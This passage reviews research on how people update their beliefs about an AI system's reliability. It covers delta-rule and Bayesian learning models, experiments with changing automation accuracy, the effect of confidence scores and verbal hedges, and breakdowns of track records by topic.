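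The psychologist Gallistel and colleagues proposed that people keep their current estimate until recent outcomes clash with it strongly enough. People then decide that the AI has changed, discard the outcomes from before the change and form a new estimate from those that came after it. They may later decide that no change took place. Beliefs that follow this rule stay constant for long stretches and then jump.

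### Which account fits best

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) compared these rules in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* They used the belief reports of 240 Australian undergraduates from three earlier experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, after excluding 20 students who did not seem to take the judgements seriously.

The students sorted ships on a map into six types. For each ship, they gave their own classification and their confidence in it, then accepted or rejected an automated recommendation. They then learned the right answer and moved a slider to show how likely they thought the automation was to be right about the next ship. They did this for 120 ships in experiment 1 and 160 in the others. The automation's reliability changed without warning in every group but one.

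| Experiment | Group | How often the automation was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 90% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| 1 | Low | 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| 2 | Start-high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55% (40 ships each) |
| 2 | Start-low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95% (40 ships each) |
| 2 | Constant | 75% for all 160 ships |
| 3 | Large, medium or small drop | 90% for 40 ships, then 30%, 50% or 70% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

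Strickland and colleagues fitted every rule to each student separately and scored the fits with the Bayesian information criterion, which favours rules that match the data closely and have few adjustable numbers. The two-speed delta rule had the best total score in seven of the eight groups. In the start-low group, it came second to memory sampling because of a single unusual student.

The ordinary delta rule did quite well, but no single learning rate can produce both the students' strong reactions to the latest outcome and the slowness with which their average estimates followed the automation's reliability. The strong reactions require a high rate, while the slow change in average estimates requires a low one.

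The ideal learner that assumes constant reliability did poorly because it gives old and new outcomes the same weight. Contingent sampling did even worse because the experimenters had fixed the number of right answers in each block of ships. In experiment 3, for example, the automation got exactly nine out of ten right in every 90% block, so after its one error it was certain to be right for the rest of that block. A student who had learned from such sequences would have raised their estimate after an error, but the students lowered theirs.

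The leading rule differed a good deal from student to student, which the group totals do not show. For 83% of the students, a single rule was clearly ahead of all the others. Among these students, one of the delta rules won for 26% to 61%, depending on the group, the "until it looks broken" rule for 9% to 37%, and the ideal learner for no more than 9% in any group.

A rule in which beliefs never change fit best for between 7% and 47% of these students, with the highest share in the small-drop group. Some of them may not have been trying. But the researchers had told everyone in experiment 3 that the automation had been 90% reliable in the past. In the small-drop group, it was right 90% of the time except for one stretch at 70%, so students who believed the stated figure had little reason to change their minds.

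Most participants didn't quite believe the stated accuracy. Their fitted starting beliefs in experiment 3 averaged between 77% and 84%, while those in the experiments without a stated figure averaged between 58% and 78%. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ and the starting beliefs are model estimates, but it fits the earlier evidence that a stated accuracy moves beliefs less than its size would suggest.

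### How far beliefs lag behind a change

On average, the students' estimates moved slowly towards the automation's true reliability but never fully reached it. The fitted slow learning rate averaged between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the group. At a rate of 0.03, closing half the gap between belief and reality takes 23 answers, and 30% of the gap remains after 40 answers, the length of most stretches in these experiments. At 0.01, two thirds of the gap remains after 40 answers. The fast rates were mostly above 0.3, which closes half the gap within two answers, but students used the fast estimate only when it was far from the slow one.

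The large-drop group shows how this affects someone watching an AI that breaks down and recovers. The table gives the average belief each of three kinds of learner would hold at the end of each stretch of 40 answers, if they all began at 70%. The delta rule with a rate of 0.04 uses this group's average slow rate.

| Learner | After 40 answers at 90% | After 40 at 30% | After 40 more at 90% | After another 40 at 90% |
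|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal learner who assumes no change (S = 10) | 86% | 61% | 70% | 75% |
| Delta rule, rate 0.04 | 86% | 41% | 80% | 88% |
| Delta rule, rate 0.1 | 90% | 31% | 89% | 90% |

The learner who would be ideal if the AI never changed does worst here, because the early good answers still affect the belief during the bad stretch, and the bad answers still affect it afterward. This learner overestimates the AI by 31 points at the end of the bad stretch and, 80 good answers later, still underestimates it by 15. The delta rule with the higher rate follows the changes much more closely, but the belief is less steady. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the belief varies from moment to moment by about 7 points, compared with about 4 at the lower rate. Recency effects are therefore sensible when the AI may change but a mistake when it is stable, and users of commercial systems seldom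 know which is the case.

*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reported the second and third of these experiments. Students who had been through a period of low reliability gave lower estimates even after the automation became reliable again. Slow learning would produce this effect without any particular bias against machines, as the table shows. Students also accepted more advice when they rated the automation above their own ability, but after a period of low reliability, their acceptance of advice followed their estimates less closely.

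### Do people move half as far as they should?

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people with the ideal learner. They recruited 240 American adults online to work with what looked like one AI assistant on spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance so that 30% were right on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied. In each round, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it, saw the correct answer and the AI's, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

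How far the ideal learner's belief moves after each answer depends on S, the weight of the starting belief, which differs from person to person. Before each task, the researchers therefore asked people what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. By the Beta-Bernoulli rule, these two beliefs should differ by 1 / (S + 1). If someone starts at 70% and would move to 75% after a right answer or 58% after a wrong one, the difference is about one sixth, so S is 5 and their starting belief has the weight of five answers.

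People's beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required. The slope was 0.52, where 1 would match the ideal learner and 0 would mean no response to the evidence. The benchmark was based on people's own answers, so they reacted less than they had said they would. This conclusion needs some caution because more than half the sets of answers failed the strictest checks, for example by implying that a right answer would lower the person's belief. When the researchers relaxed the checks or filled in a standard value for S, the slope was between 0.47 and 0.49.

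#### The reports that never moved

*The Belief Update Gate*, a reanalysis the same researchers published in August 2026, changes how this average should be read. Of the 7,200 reports, 67.3% were identical to the one before, and 76.4% differed from it by less than 5 points. The average slope of one half therefore came from combining many reports that did not move with fewer that moved a good deal, not from people each moving half as far as they should. Among reports that changed, with starting belief and other factors held equal, people ended about 19 points higher after a right answer than after a wrong one.

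| Reports included | Slope against the ideal learner | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reports with a usable benchmark | 0.494 | 0.405 to 0.586 |
| Without the series best described as never changing | 0.682 | 0.590 to 0.792 |
| Only series with at least two changes | 0.719 | 0.617 to 0.835 |
| Only reports that changed | 0.949 | 0.831 to 1.081 |

The last row leaves out reports that didn't change, even though it is meant to measure how much reports change, so it can't show that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention. Suppose an ideal learner would raise their belief by 4 points after each of four right answers. One user ignores every other answer and raises their report by 4 points after the rest. Another user's belief rises by only 2 points after each answer, and they don't move the slider until the change reaches 4 points. Both users report no change, up 4,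 no change, up 4. Their slope is 0.5 over all the reports and exactly 1 over those that changed. Both finish 8 points short of the ideal learner's 16-point rise, and the second user paid attention to every answer but learned only half as much from each as the ideal learner would.

People may report the same estimate again because their belief didn't change, because it changed too little to seem worth reporting, or because they think in round numbers. An ideal learner who starts at 90%, with a starting belief that counts as much as ten answers, should go up by only 0.9 points after a first right answer, and anyone who rounds to the nearest 5 would leave the slider where it was. People may also repeat an estimate because they are tired of giving the same kind of estimate 30 times.

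Some of the evidence fits these harmless explanations. People were more likely to change their report when the outcome was further from what they expected, and they changed it slightly more often in the first three rounds of a task (36% or 37% of the time) than later (29% to 33%). People would show both patterns if they updated sensibly but reported only the larger changes.

Other evidence suggests that some people really did not learn. Participants who never changed a report in all 30 rounds had seen outcomes just as surprising as everyone else's. Their estimates were wrong by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and end of a task, while everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. An ideal learner who gave their starting belief the same weight as ten answers would have halved the error, to about 15 points. Ten rounds of feedback on every answer therefore brought most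 people's beliefs closer to the truth, though still not very close, and left some people's stated beliefs unchanged.

Biswas and colleagues found that none of the traits they tested predicted who left their reports unchanged. These were people's confidence, their accuracy at the task, their knowledge of AI and their general trust in automation. The tendency still depended partly on the person. A rule of no change best described the reports of 42 people in all three tasks, while for another 125 people it was not the best description in any task.

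The researchers also fitted 18 learning rules to each series of ten reports. Among the 13 that could predict a whole series from the starting belief and the outcomes, the no-change rule was most often the best fit, for 35.5% of the series. A delta rule with separate learning rates for good and bad news was second, at 26.1%, and the standard ideal learner fit best for only 0.9%. These classifications are unreliable because ten reports are too few to tell similar rules apart. When the researchers generated artificial data from the good-and-bad-news rule, their method identified it correctly only 40% of the time.

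#### Sluggish learners and jumpy ones

Strickland and colleagues' students reacted strongly to the latest outcome, whereas Biswas and colleagues' participants mostly seemed not to react to it. The way people gave their estimates may partly explain the difference. Hutchinson and colleagues reset the slider to 50% before each report, so a student who wanted to repeat an earlier estimate had to find it again. Strickland and colleagues point out that Gallistel's experiments left the slider at the person's last answer, which made it easiest to leave the estimate unchanged, and that this may be why beliefs there seemed to move in jumps. However, resetting the slider may keep people's estimates too close to 50%.

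The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. A two-speed learner with a slow rate of 0.03 changes their belief by 1 to 3 points after most outcomes and occasionally makes a large jump. Someone who rounds would report the small changes as no change. But nobody has tested this explanation by fitting the two-speed rule to Biswas and colleagues' data.

This difference affects how to improve feedback. If people have stopped taking in the outcomes, more verdicts of the same kind will not help them. If they take the outcomes in but give too much weight to the last few, they may need a running total more than another verdict. An experiment could distinguish these problems by paying people for accurate estimates and occasionally asking them how many answers the AI had got right so far. Someone who remembers the count but doesn't change their estimate has a different problem from someone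 who never noticed the errors.

### From belief to reliance

In the original study, people were more likely to let the AI answer when they estimated its accuracy to be higher. The odds were roughly twice as high at an estimate of 80% as at 40%. When the researchers controlled for beliefs about the AI, people with more confidence in their own ability were less likely to let it answer, though this effect was slightly weaker. This agrees with Hutchinson and colleagues' finding that students compared the automation with themselves.

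The link with belief was strongest in the grammar task and weakest for questions about pictures, where people already let the AI answer more often. Since the researchers did not assign beliefs at random, they can't rule out that something else, such as how hard a question looked, affected both the estimates and the decisions. Still, the pattern supports the assumption that people's decisions depend on their beliefs, at least when the only choice is whether to use the AI.

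### Carrying a belief from one task to the next

A user who has seen an AI do well at one task has to decide what to expect from it at another. In the original study, people whose estimate of the AI's reliability was 10 points higher than others' at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about 3 or 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry beliefs over from one task to the next when they should start afresh.

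A simpler explanation is that some people give higher numbers throughout. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation began each task with an estimate 8.4 points higher. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the carryover shrank from 3 points in 10 to 0.4 in 10, which was indistinguishable from zero.

That test probably overcorrects and understates any carryover between tasks. It uses only two transitions per person, from the first task to the second and from the second to the third. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high estimate will tend to finish it with a high one too, but will probably start the third closer to their usual level. Their starting estimate therefore falls after a high finish, which hides some of any real carryover.

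The order of the tasks gives better evidence because the researchers assigned it at random, so personality can't explain its effect. Each 10-point increase in the AI's accuracy on one task raised people's starting estimate for the next by about 0.9 points. Someone who had just seen the AI get 90% of the picture questions right therefore began the next task with an estimate about 5 points higher than someone who had just seen it get 30% of the grammar questions right. This suggests that experience with one task carries over weakly to the next.

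Carrying a belief about an AI's reliability from one task to another can be reasonable when people don't know whether its accuracy on the two is related. The AI's accuracy on grammar was no useful guide to its accuracy on travel, because the researchers had fixed both in advance. But participants couldn't know this, and a system that does one thing badly may well do others badly too. A careful learner would let results from one task slightly change their expectations of another, then give those earlier results less and less weight as results from the new task came in.

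## Confidence shown with each answer, and learning what it is worth

Unlike a track record, a confidence score applies to an answer that nobody has checked yet, so it might help users spot wrong answers. It can help only to the extent that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

### Calibrated scores and useful scores

A system's scores are calibrated if about 70% of answers scored 70% are right, and likewise for every other score. The table compares three systems that each get 70 of 100 questions right. The user has a 60% chance of being right on any question and follows the system whenever its score is above 60%.

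| System | Scores shown | Right answers | Calibrated? | AUROC | User's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | Yes | 0.50 | 70 |
| Sorted | 90% on 60, 40% on 40 | 54 of 60, 16 of 40 | Yes | 0.79 | 78 |
| Inflated | 99% on 60, 80% on 40 | 54 of 60, 16 of 40 | No | 0.79 | 70 |

The flat system's scores give the user no information beyond its overall accuracy. The inflated system's scores lead the user to follow every answer. If the user learns that a score of 80% means 40%, they can ignore those answers and get 78 right, as with the sorted system. Experience can therefore make up for bad calibration, but not for a lack of discrimination.

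Calibration is also easier for developers to fix than discrimination. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a simple formula applied after training can often correct calibration, whereas improving discrimination usually requires changes to the model or its training. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, so the sorted system in the table is fairly typical. Some of those results come from models as old as GPT-4, and newer models may do better.

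### Whether scores improve decisions

An early experiment found that confidence scores can change how much people rely on an AI without improving their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 online workers predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right in 75% of cases, and participants alone were right in 65%. Participants who saw the AI's confidence scores followed the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who saw no scores followed it about equally often at every confidence level. However, participants' final answers were no more accurate with scores than without.

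The likely reason is that the cases that were difficult for the AI were difficult for people too. Participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so a low score was a reason to doubt an answer that was still more likely to be right than their own. When the AI was confident, they mostly agreed with it already. The experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight groups, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

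Confidence scores improved decisions in the experiment Li and Steyvers ran to test their theory. In each of 100 rounds, 110 Americans judged which of four colours of dots was most common, saw an AI's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the right one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five AIs.

| AI's accuracy | AUROC of its scores | People's accuracy before advice | After advice | Predicted for an ideal user |
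|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The predictions come from putting each group's figures into Li and Steyvers' formula. It assumes that users know how likely the AI is to be right at each confidence score, follow the AI when it is more likely to be right than they are, and are equally sure of all their own answers. People can also consider how unsure they are of a particular answer, which may explain why the first group did slightly better than predicted.

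People got most of the benefit the scores offered. The AI that was right 55% of the time helped them more than three AIs that were right 66% of the time, because its scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. When the scores separated them less well, at an AUROC of 0.76, which is closer to what language models achieve, people finished only 2 points higher than with random scores.

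### When the scores mislead

People also act on misleading confidence labels. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a scripted AI that was right on ten of them. The AI labelled its confidence in each answer high, medium or low. The researchers called a label calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. After seeing the advice, participants improved by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on the seven with miscalibrated ones. They rated the advice almost as useful with miscalibrated labels (2.09 on a four-point scale) as with calibrated ones (2.21).

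This is an odd use of "calibrated", because a single answer can't show whether a system is calibrated. A calibrated system is still wrong on one in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Their experiment compares puzzles where the label showed high confidence in a correct answer or low confidence in a wrong one with puzzles where the reverse was true. Anyone who follows high-confidence advice and ignores low-confidence advice will do better on the first group. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles themselves may explain part of the difference.

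People in the experiment did respond strongly to such labels. The researchers' index of rejecting correct advice was about 11 times as high when the AI expressed low confidence as when it expressed high confidence. Their index of accepting wrong advice was about three times as high with high confidence as with low.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied the calibration of a whole system instead. In experiment 1, 126 people judged which of three American cities a photograph showed. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants practised on ten photographs without learning the outcomes, then rated their trust and said whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high. Finally, they judged 30 more photographs, again without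 learning the outcomes.

Experiment 2 repeated this with 126 new participants and gave them much more help. Before the practice round, the researchers told them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants then saw the outcome of each practice photograph and the AI's overall accuracy. The table gives the results of experiments 1 and 2, in that order.

| AI's average confidence | People who recognised the miscalibration | Trust in the AI's predictions | Accuracy gained from advice |
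|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29%, then 76% | 5.0, then 4.4 | 6.5 points, then 7.0 |
| 70% (about right) | – | 5.2, then 5.0 | 11.9 points, then 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 26%, then 74% | 5.2, then 4.4 | 7.2 points, then 8.0 |

Without help, people recognised miscalibration no more often than if they had picked one of the three descriptions at random. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right, and they trusted all three versions about equally. Miscalibration still cut the benefit of the advice to their decisions by about 40%, whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident.

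With help, most people recognised the problem and trusted the AI less, but their decisions did not improve. Those with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often than in experiment 1, but they also rejected correct advice more often, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

Some of the lost trust was reasonable, because people who had believed the overconfident AI's scores had grounds to lower their estimate of its accuracy. But people who learned that an AI was underconfident also trusted its predictions less, even though this meant it was more accurate than its scores suggested. Li and colleagues suggest that people see an AI's low confidence as a lack of skill, as they would a colleague's hesitation.

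The wording of the warnings may have contributed. They illustrated miscalibration with a gap of 20 percentage points, such as 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, when the real gap was 10. Ten outcomes were far too few to correct that impression. Telling 80% accuracy from 70% takes about 109 answers, by the same formula that gave 83 for telling 90% from 80%. The comparison between the experiments also needs some caution, because the researchers ran them one after the other and did not randomly assign people to them.

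Milder miscalibration may make little difference. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed rain forecasts to 150 people and predictions of loan repayment to 175. Correcting the forecasts' calibration changed neither people's stated trust nor how closely their decisions followed the forecasts. But the original forecasts had an expected calibration error of only 0.09 for rain and 0.06 for loans, and only 30 or 35 people saw each version.

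Nizri and colleagues exaggerated the calibrated probabilities, moving high ones up and low ones down, to offset people's tendency to treat a 90% chance as smaller than it is. Decisions then followed the forecasts more closely, but the researchers did not report whether those decisions turned out better. A system that exaggerates on purpose would also mislead any user who takes its numbers literally.

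### Learning what the scores mean

People can correct much larger distortions if they see the outcome every time. In *Learning to Trust* (March 2026), Li and Steyvers had 200 people judge an AI's answers from its confidence alone. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw the AI's answer for the most common colour and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, earned a cent for a correct judgement, and saw the outcome immediately.

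The dots were a cover story. Every colour had the same number, so participants could learn nothing by looking, and the AI was "right" on half the rounds whatever they saw. The researchers assigned people at random to four kinds of confidence:

| Kind of confidence | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Best rule | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
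| Standard | 73% | 27% | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | Accept above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | Accept above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people shown overconfident or underconfident scores did as well as people shown standard ones. They had also become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which few kinds of feedback achieve. People shown overconfident scores accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

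#### A formula for reading a score

Li and Steyvers describe each participant with a linear-in-log-odds formula. It turns the AI's score c into v, the chance that the participant thinks the answer has of being right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The log-odds of a probability is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The number b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers the participant's belief at every score. The number w is sensitivity, or how much the participant's belief changes with the score. Someone who takes scores at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. Someone who ignores them has w = 0, and someone whose belief falls as the score rises has a negative w.

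After each outcome, both numbers change in proportion to the participant's surprise. If g is 1 when the AI was right and 0 when it was wrong, then

new b = b + (learning rate for b) × (g − v)

new w = w + (learning rate for w) × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

This is the delta rule again, applied to the meaning of the scores instead of a single estimate of accuracy. Each learning rate has one value when the AI is right and another when it is wrong.

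Suppose a participant in the overconfident group starts with b = 0.6 and w = 0.7, close to the averages that the researchers estimated. The AI gives an answer with a score of 90%, whose log-odds are 2.2. The participant's own log-odds are 0.6 + 0.7 × 2.2 = 2.14, which is a belief of 89%. The answer turns out to be wrong, so the surprise is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. For wrong answers in this group, the average learning rates were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w:

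new b = 0.6 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19

new w = 0.7 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.2 = 0.60

One confident mistake lowers this participant's trust in answers with a score of 90%, which they now give an 82% chance of being correct. It also lowers their estimate for answers with a score of 50%, from 65% to 55%, although they have seen no answer with that score.

After 50 rounds, baseline trust in the overconfident group averaged −1.9 and sensitivity about 2.8. A participant with those values accepts answers with scores above about 66%, which is fairly close to the best rule. The same calculation gives a threshold of 29% for the underconfident group. At the start, both groups accepted answers with scores as low as 30% or lower.

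Sensitivity rose well above 1 even in the standard group. This was justified, because that group's scores were also miscalibrated, being much too underconfident. Based on how the researchers generated the scores, an answer with a score of 60% was right about 96% of the time.

#### People who did not learn

In the reversed group, 44% of people still judged the AI correctly in at most 60% of rounds 31 to 50, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Both those who learned and those who didn't started with a positive sensitivity to the scores. Those who learned ended with an average of −2.15, so they had come to treat a higher score as a sign that the AI was less likely to be right. Those who didn't learn ended at about zero.

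Li and Steyvers conclude that these people could not override their initial belief that high confidence means a right answer. But a sensitivity of zero means that, on average, they no longer acted on that belief. They may have noticed that the scores didn't work as expected and decided they were useless. People who stopped trying and pressed buttons at random would also show an average sensitivity of zero.

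#### How far the learning would carry over

The experiment made learning unusually easy. Participants had only the score to go on, with no opinion of their own or persuasive explanation to weigh against it. They always saw the outcome immediately, while they still remembered the score. In contrast, Li and colleagues' participants practised without seeing outcomes and noticed nothing wrong.

The scores were also far better than real ones. An ideal user could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, and the AUROC was above 0.99. With a typical language model's AUROC of 0.79, even an ideal user would have been right only about 72% of the time. Each outcome would also have been weaker evidence of what the scores meant, so people would probably have learned more slowly.

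### Slow recovery after confident mistakes

If an AI's confidence scores go wrong for a while, users may remain wary long after the scores become reliable again. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then saw the outcome. Some participants saw reliable scores throughout. For others, the AI behaved normally for ten questions, gave a run of wrong answers with scores between 70% and 100%, and then returned to normal.

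| Confident mistakes | Average winnings per question afterwards | Average bet after question 40 | Judgements correct after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

More than 25 questions after the last of five confident mistakes, people could judge the AI's answers almost as well as people who had seen no such mistakes, but they still bet 1.5 cents less. Each bet could win or lose the same amount, so betting the full 10 cents on any judgement more likely right than wrong would have won the most on average. With 90% of judgements correct, a 10-cent bet wins 8 cents on average and a 5.3-cent bet about 4.2. Most of the lasting cost to this group therefore came from cautious betting rather than from misreading the confidence scores.

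People could also bet that an answer was wrong, so a small bet doesn't necessarily show distrust of the AI. It may reflect doubt about their own judgement, or a dislike of losing money, which would explain why even the people who saw no confident mistakes bet too little. Some caution was also sensible, because nobody had told participants that the bad run was over, and a system that has failed five times in a row may fail again.

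Low confidence scores on right answers did less damage than high scores on wrong ones. In the main experiment, people won 5.2 cents per question with reliable scores, 4.2 after five right answers shown with low confidence, and 4.0 after five wrong answers shown with high confidence. When the confident mistakes were all about mathematics or all about trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that kind of question and by 0.5 cents on the other.

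### Confidence in words

Chatbots usually express confidence in words, if at all, and readers have to guess what the words mean. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines earlier surveys of how people translate such phrases into numbers. On average, people take "very likely" to mean about 85%, "quite likely" 72% and "somewhat likely" 59%. But people disagree a good deal. In a 1982 study, the middle half of the values for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%.

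Words that express confidence are informative only if a model uses them differently for right and wrong answers. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked three models from 2024 to answer exam questions and include a phrase expressing their certainty. In English, GPT-4o was wrong on 11% of the answers that it worded with near-total certainty and on about 19% of all answers, so its wording was somewhat informative. The other two models, both Llama models, were about equally accurate whether they sounded sure or unsure. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites more recent evidence that models' hedges do not reliably reflect their underlying certainty.

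Rathi and colleagues also showed bilingual speakers difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and asked them to choose between relying on the AI and looking the answer up. They relied on strongly worded answers 65% of the time. The researchers call this over-reliance, but GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were right about 85% of the time across the languages tested, so whether 65% is too high depends on how much trouble it is to look something up.

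The comparison between languages is more informative because the same people answered in both. Japanese speakers relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English at every level of certainty, including when it hedged. Hedging is ordinary politeness in Japanese, so readers give it less weight. A developer who tunes a chatbot's hedges on English speakers can't assume the same hedges will work in other languages.

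Leaving out any mention of confidence also affects how much people trust an answer. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements even more than on strongly worded ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read models' ordinary explanations mostly overestimated how accurate the answers were. Their estimates were much further from the truth than the models' internal confidence. Li and Steyvers report that people became better at identifying the right answers when the explanations conveyed that confidence.

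Hedges work well when they appear on an AI's wrong contributions, but people also heed them when the AI is right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) first added hedges only to the AI's wrong contributions, which a real system could not do. Acceptance of those contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right ones barely changed. The study then let the AI hedge according to its own uncertainty, and it hedged 29 wrong contributions and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that could be due to chance, and acceptance of the right ones fell from 87% to 49%.

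More detailed signals don't necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which some people saw uncertainty marked on individual words of an AI's answer. They agreed with the AI more often but did not get better at detecting its errors. Others saw the AI's uncertainty about each relationship it described, and they clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They seem to have used this information as a substitute for checking.

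## Track records broken down by kind of question and set beside the user's own

Like a useful confidence score, a track record broken down by kind of question can show where an AI is likely to fail, which an overall figure hides. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of history questions and 65% of arithmetic questions, and two users each ask equal numbers of both:

| | AI | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
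| History | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| Arithmetic | 65% | 75% | 60% |
| Overall | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| Score if the user follows the AI on everything | – | 80% | 80% |
| Score if the user picks the better source for each subject | – | 85% | 80% |

Users who know only the overall figures should follow the AI on everything. With the breakdown, user A can do the arithmetic alone and gain 5 points, but user B gains nothing because the AI is better at both subjects. So a breakdown helps only if it reveals a kind of question on which the user does better than the AI, and users also need to know their own record to see that.

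### Learning where an AI fails

People can sometimes work out an AI's weak spots. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the line between the cases an AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong its error boundary. The paper argues that people learn this boundary more easily when it is simple and predictable. The boundary is simpler if the AI fails only for older patients with high blood pressure than if it also fails for younger patients with low blood pressure. A boundary is fully predictable if the AI always fails on one side of it and never on the other.

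A boundary can look random to a user who doesn't have the same information as the AI. A doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking a medicine, but the AI may have no record of it. The AI may also use measurements that the doctor hasn't seen.

Bansal and colleagues tested these ideas with a game about an assembly line. Players had to decide whether each object was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They couldn't learn to spot defects themselves, because the researchers had made up the rule at random. They could accept Marvin's answer, which won 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that found the true answer but paid nothing. If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting its answer pays on average

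4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

This is positive only when p is above 80%. If Marvin is right exactly 80% of the time, a player who accepts every answer earns nothing on average. But if all its mistakes are on small circles, and these make up a fifth of the objects, a player who knows this can accept only its answers about other objects and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

Players slowly got better at this with practice. One player, whose version of Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to reject its answers on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and made most of their wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds. Players as a group earned more when one pair of features described all the errors than when two pairs were needed, and they usually earned less when the objects had more features. They also learned predictable boundaries more easily.

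Each version of the game had 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This probably made learning look easier than it was. Real systems are also unlikely to follow such a neat rule in when they fail, and an update can change the pattern after users have learned it.

### Errors on easy questions and errors on hard ones

People's estimates of an AI's accuracy depend partly on which questions it gets wrong. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, first had 305 people answer questions without help to see which ones they found hard. The questions were about whether someone in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend and whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. The researchers then made up three sets of AI advice that were equally accurate overall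 but wrong on different questions: those most people got wrong, those most people got right, and a random selection.

Another 596 people answered 25 questions with one of these AIs and learned after each whether they and the AI had been right. They then answered 25 more without this feedback. The table shows the researchers' model-based estimates of how often participants who had disagreed with the AI switched to its answer.

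| Where the AI made its mistakes | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions people find hard | 47% | 34% |
| Random questions | 37% | 21% |
| Questions people find easy | 36% | 12% |

Participants estimated the accuracy of the AI that failed on hard questions at about 74% and that of the AI that failed on easy ones at about 68%. The true accuracy of both was about 75%, averaged over the versions in the study. So even after seeing outcomes, people underestimated an AI that made mistakes they would have avoided.

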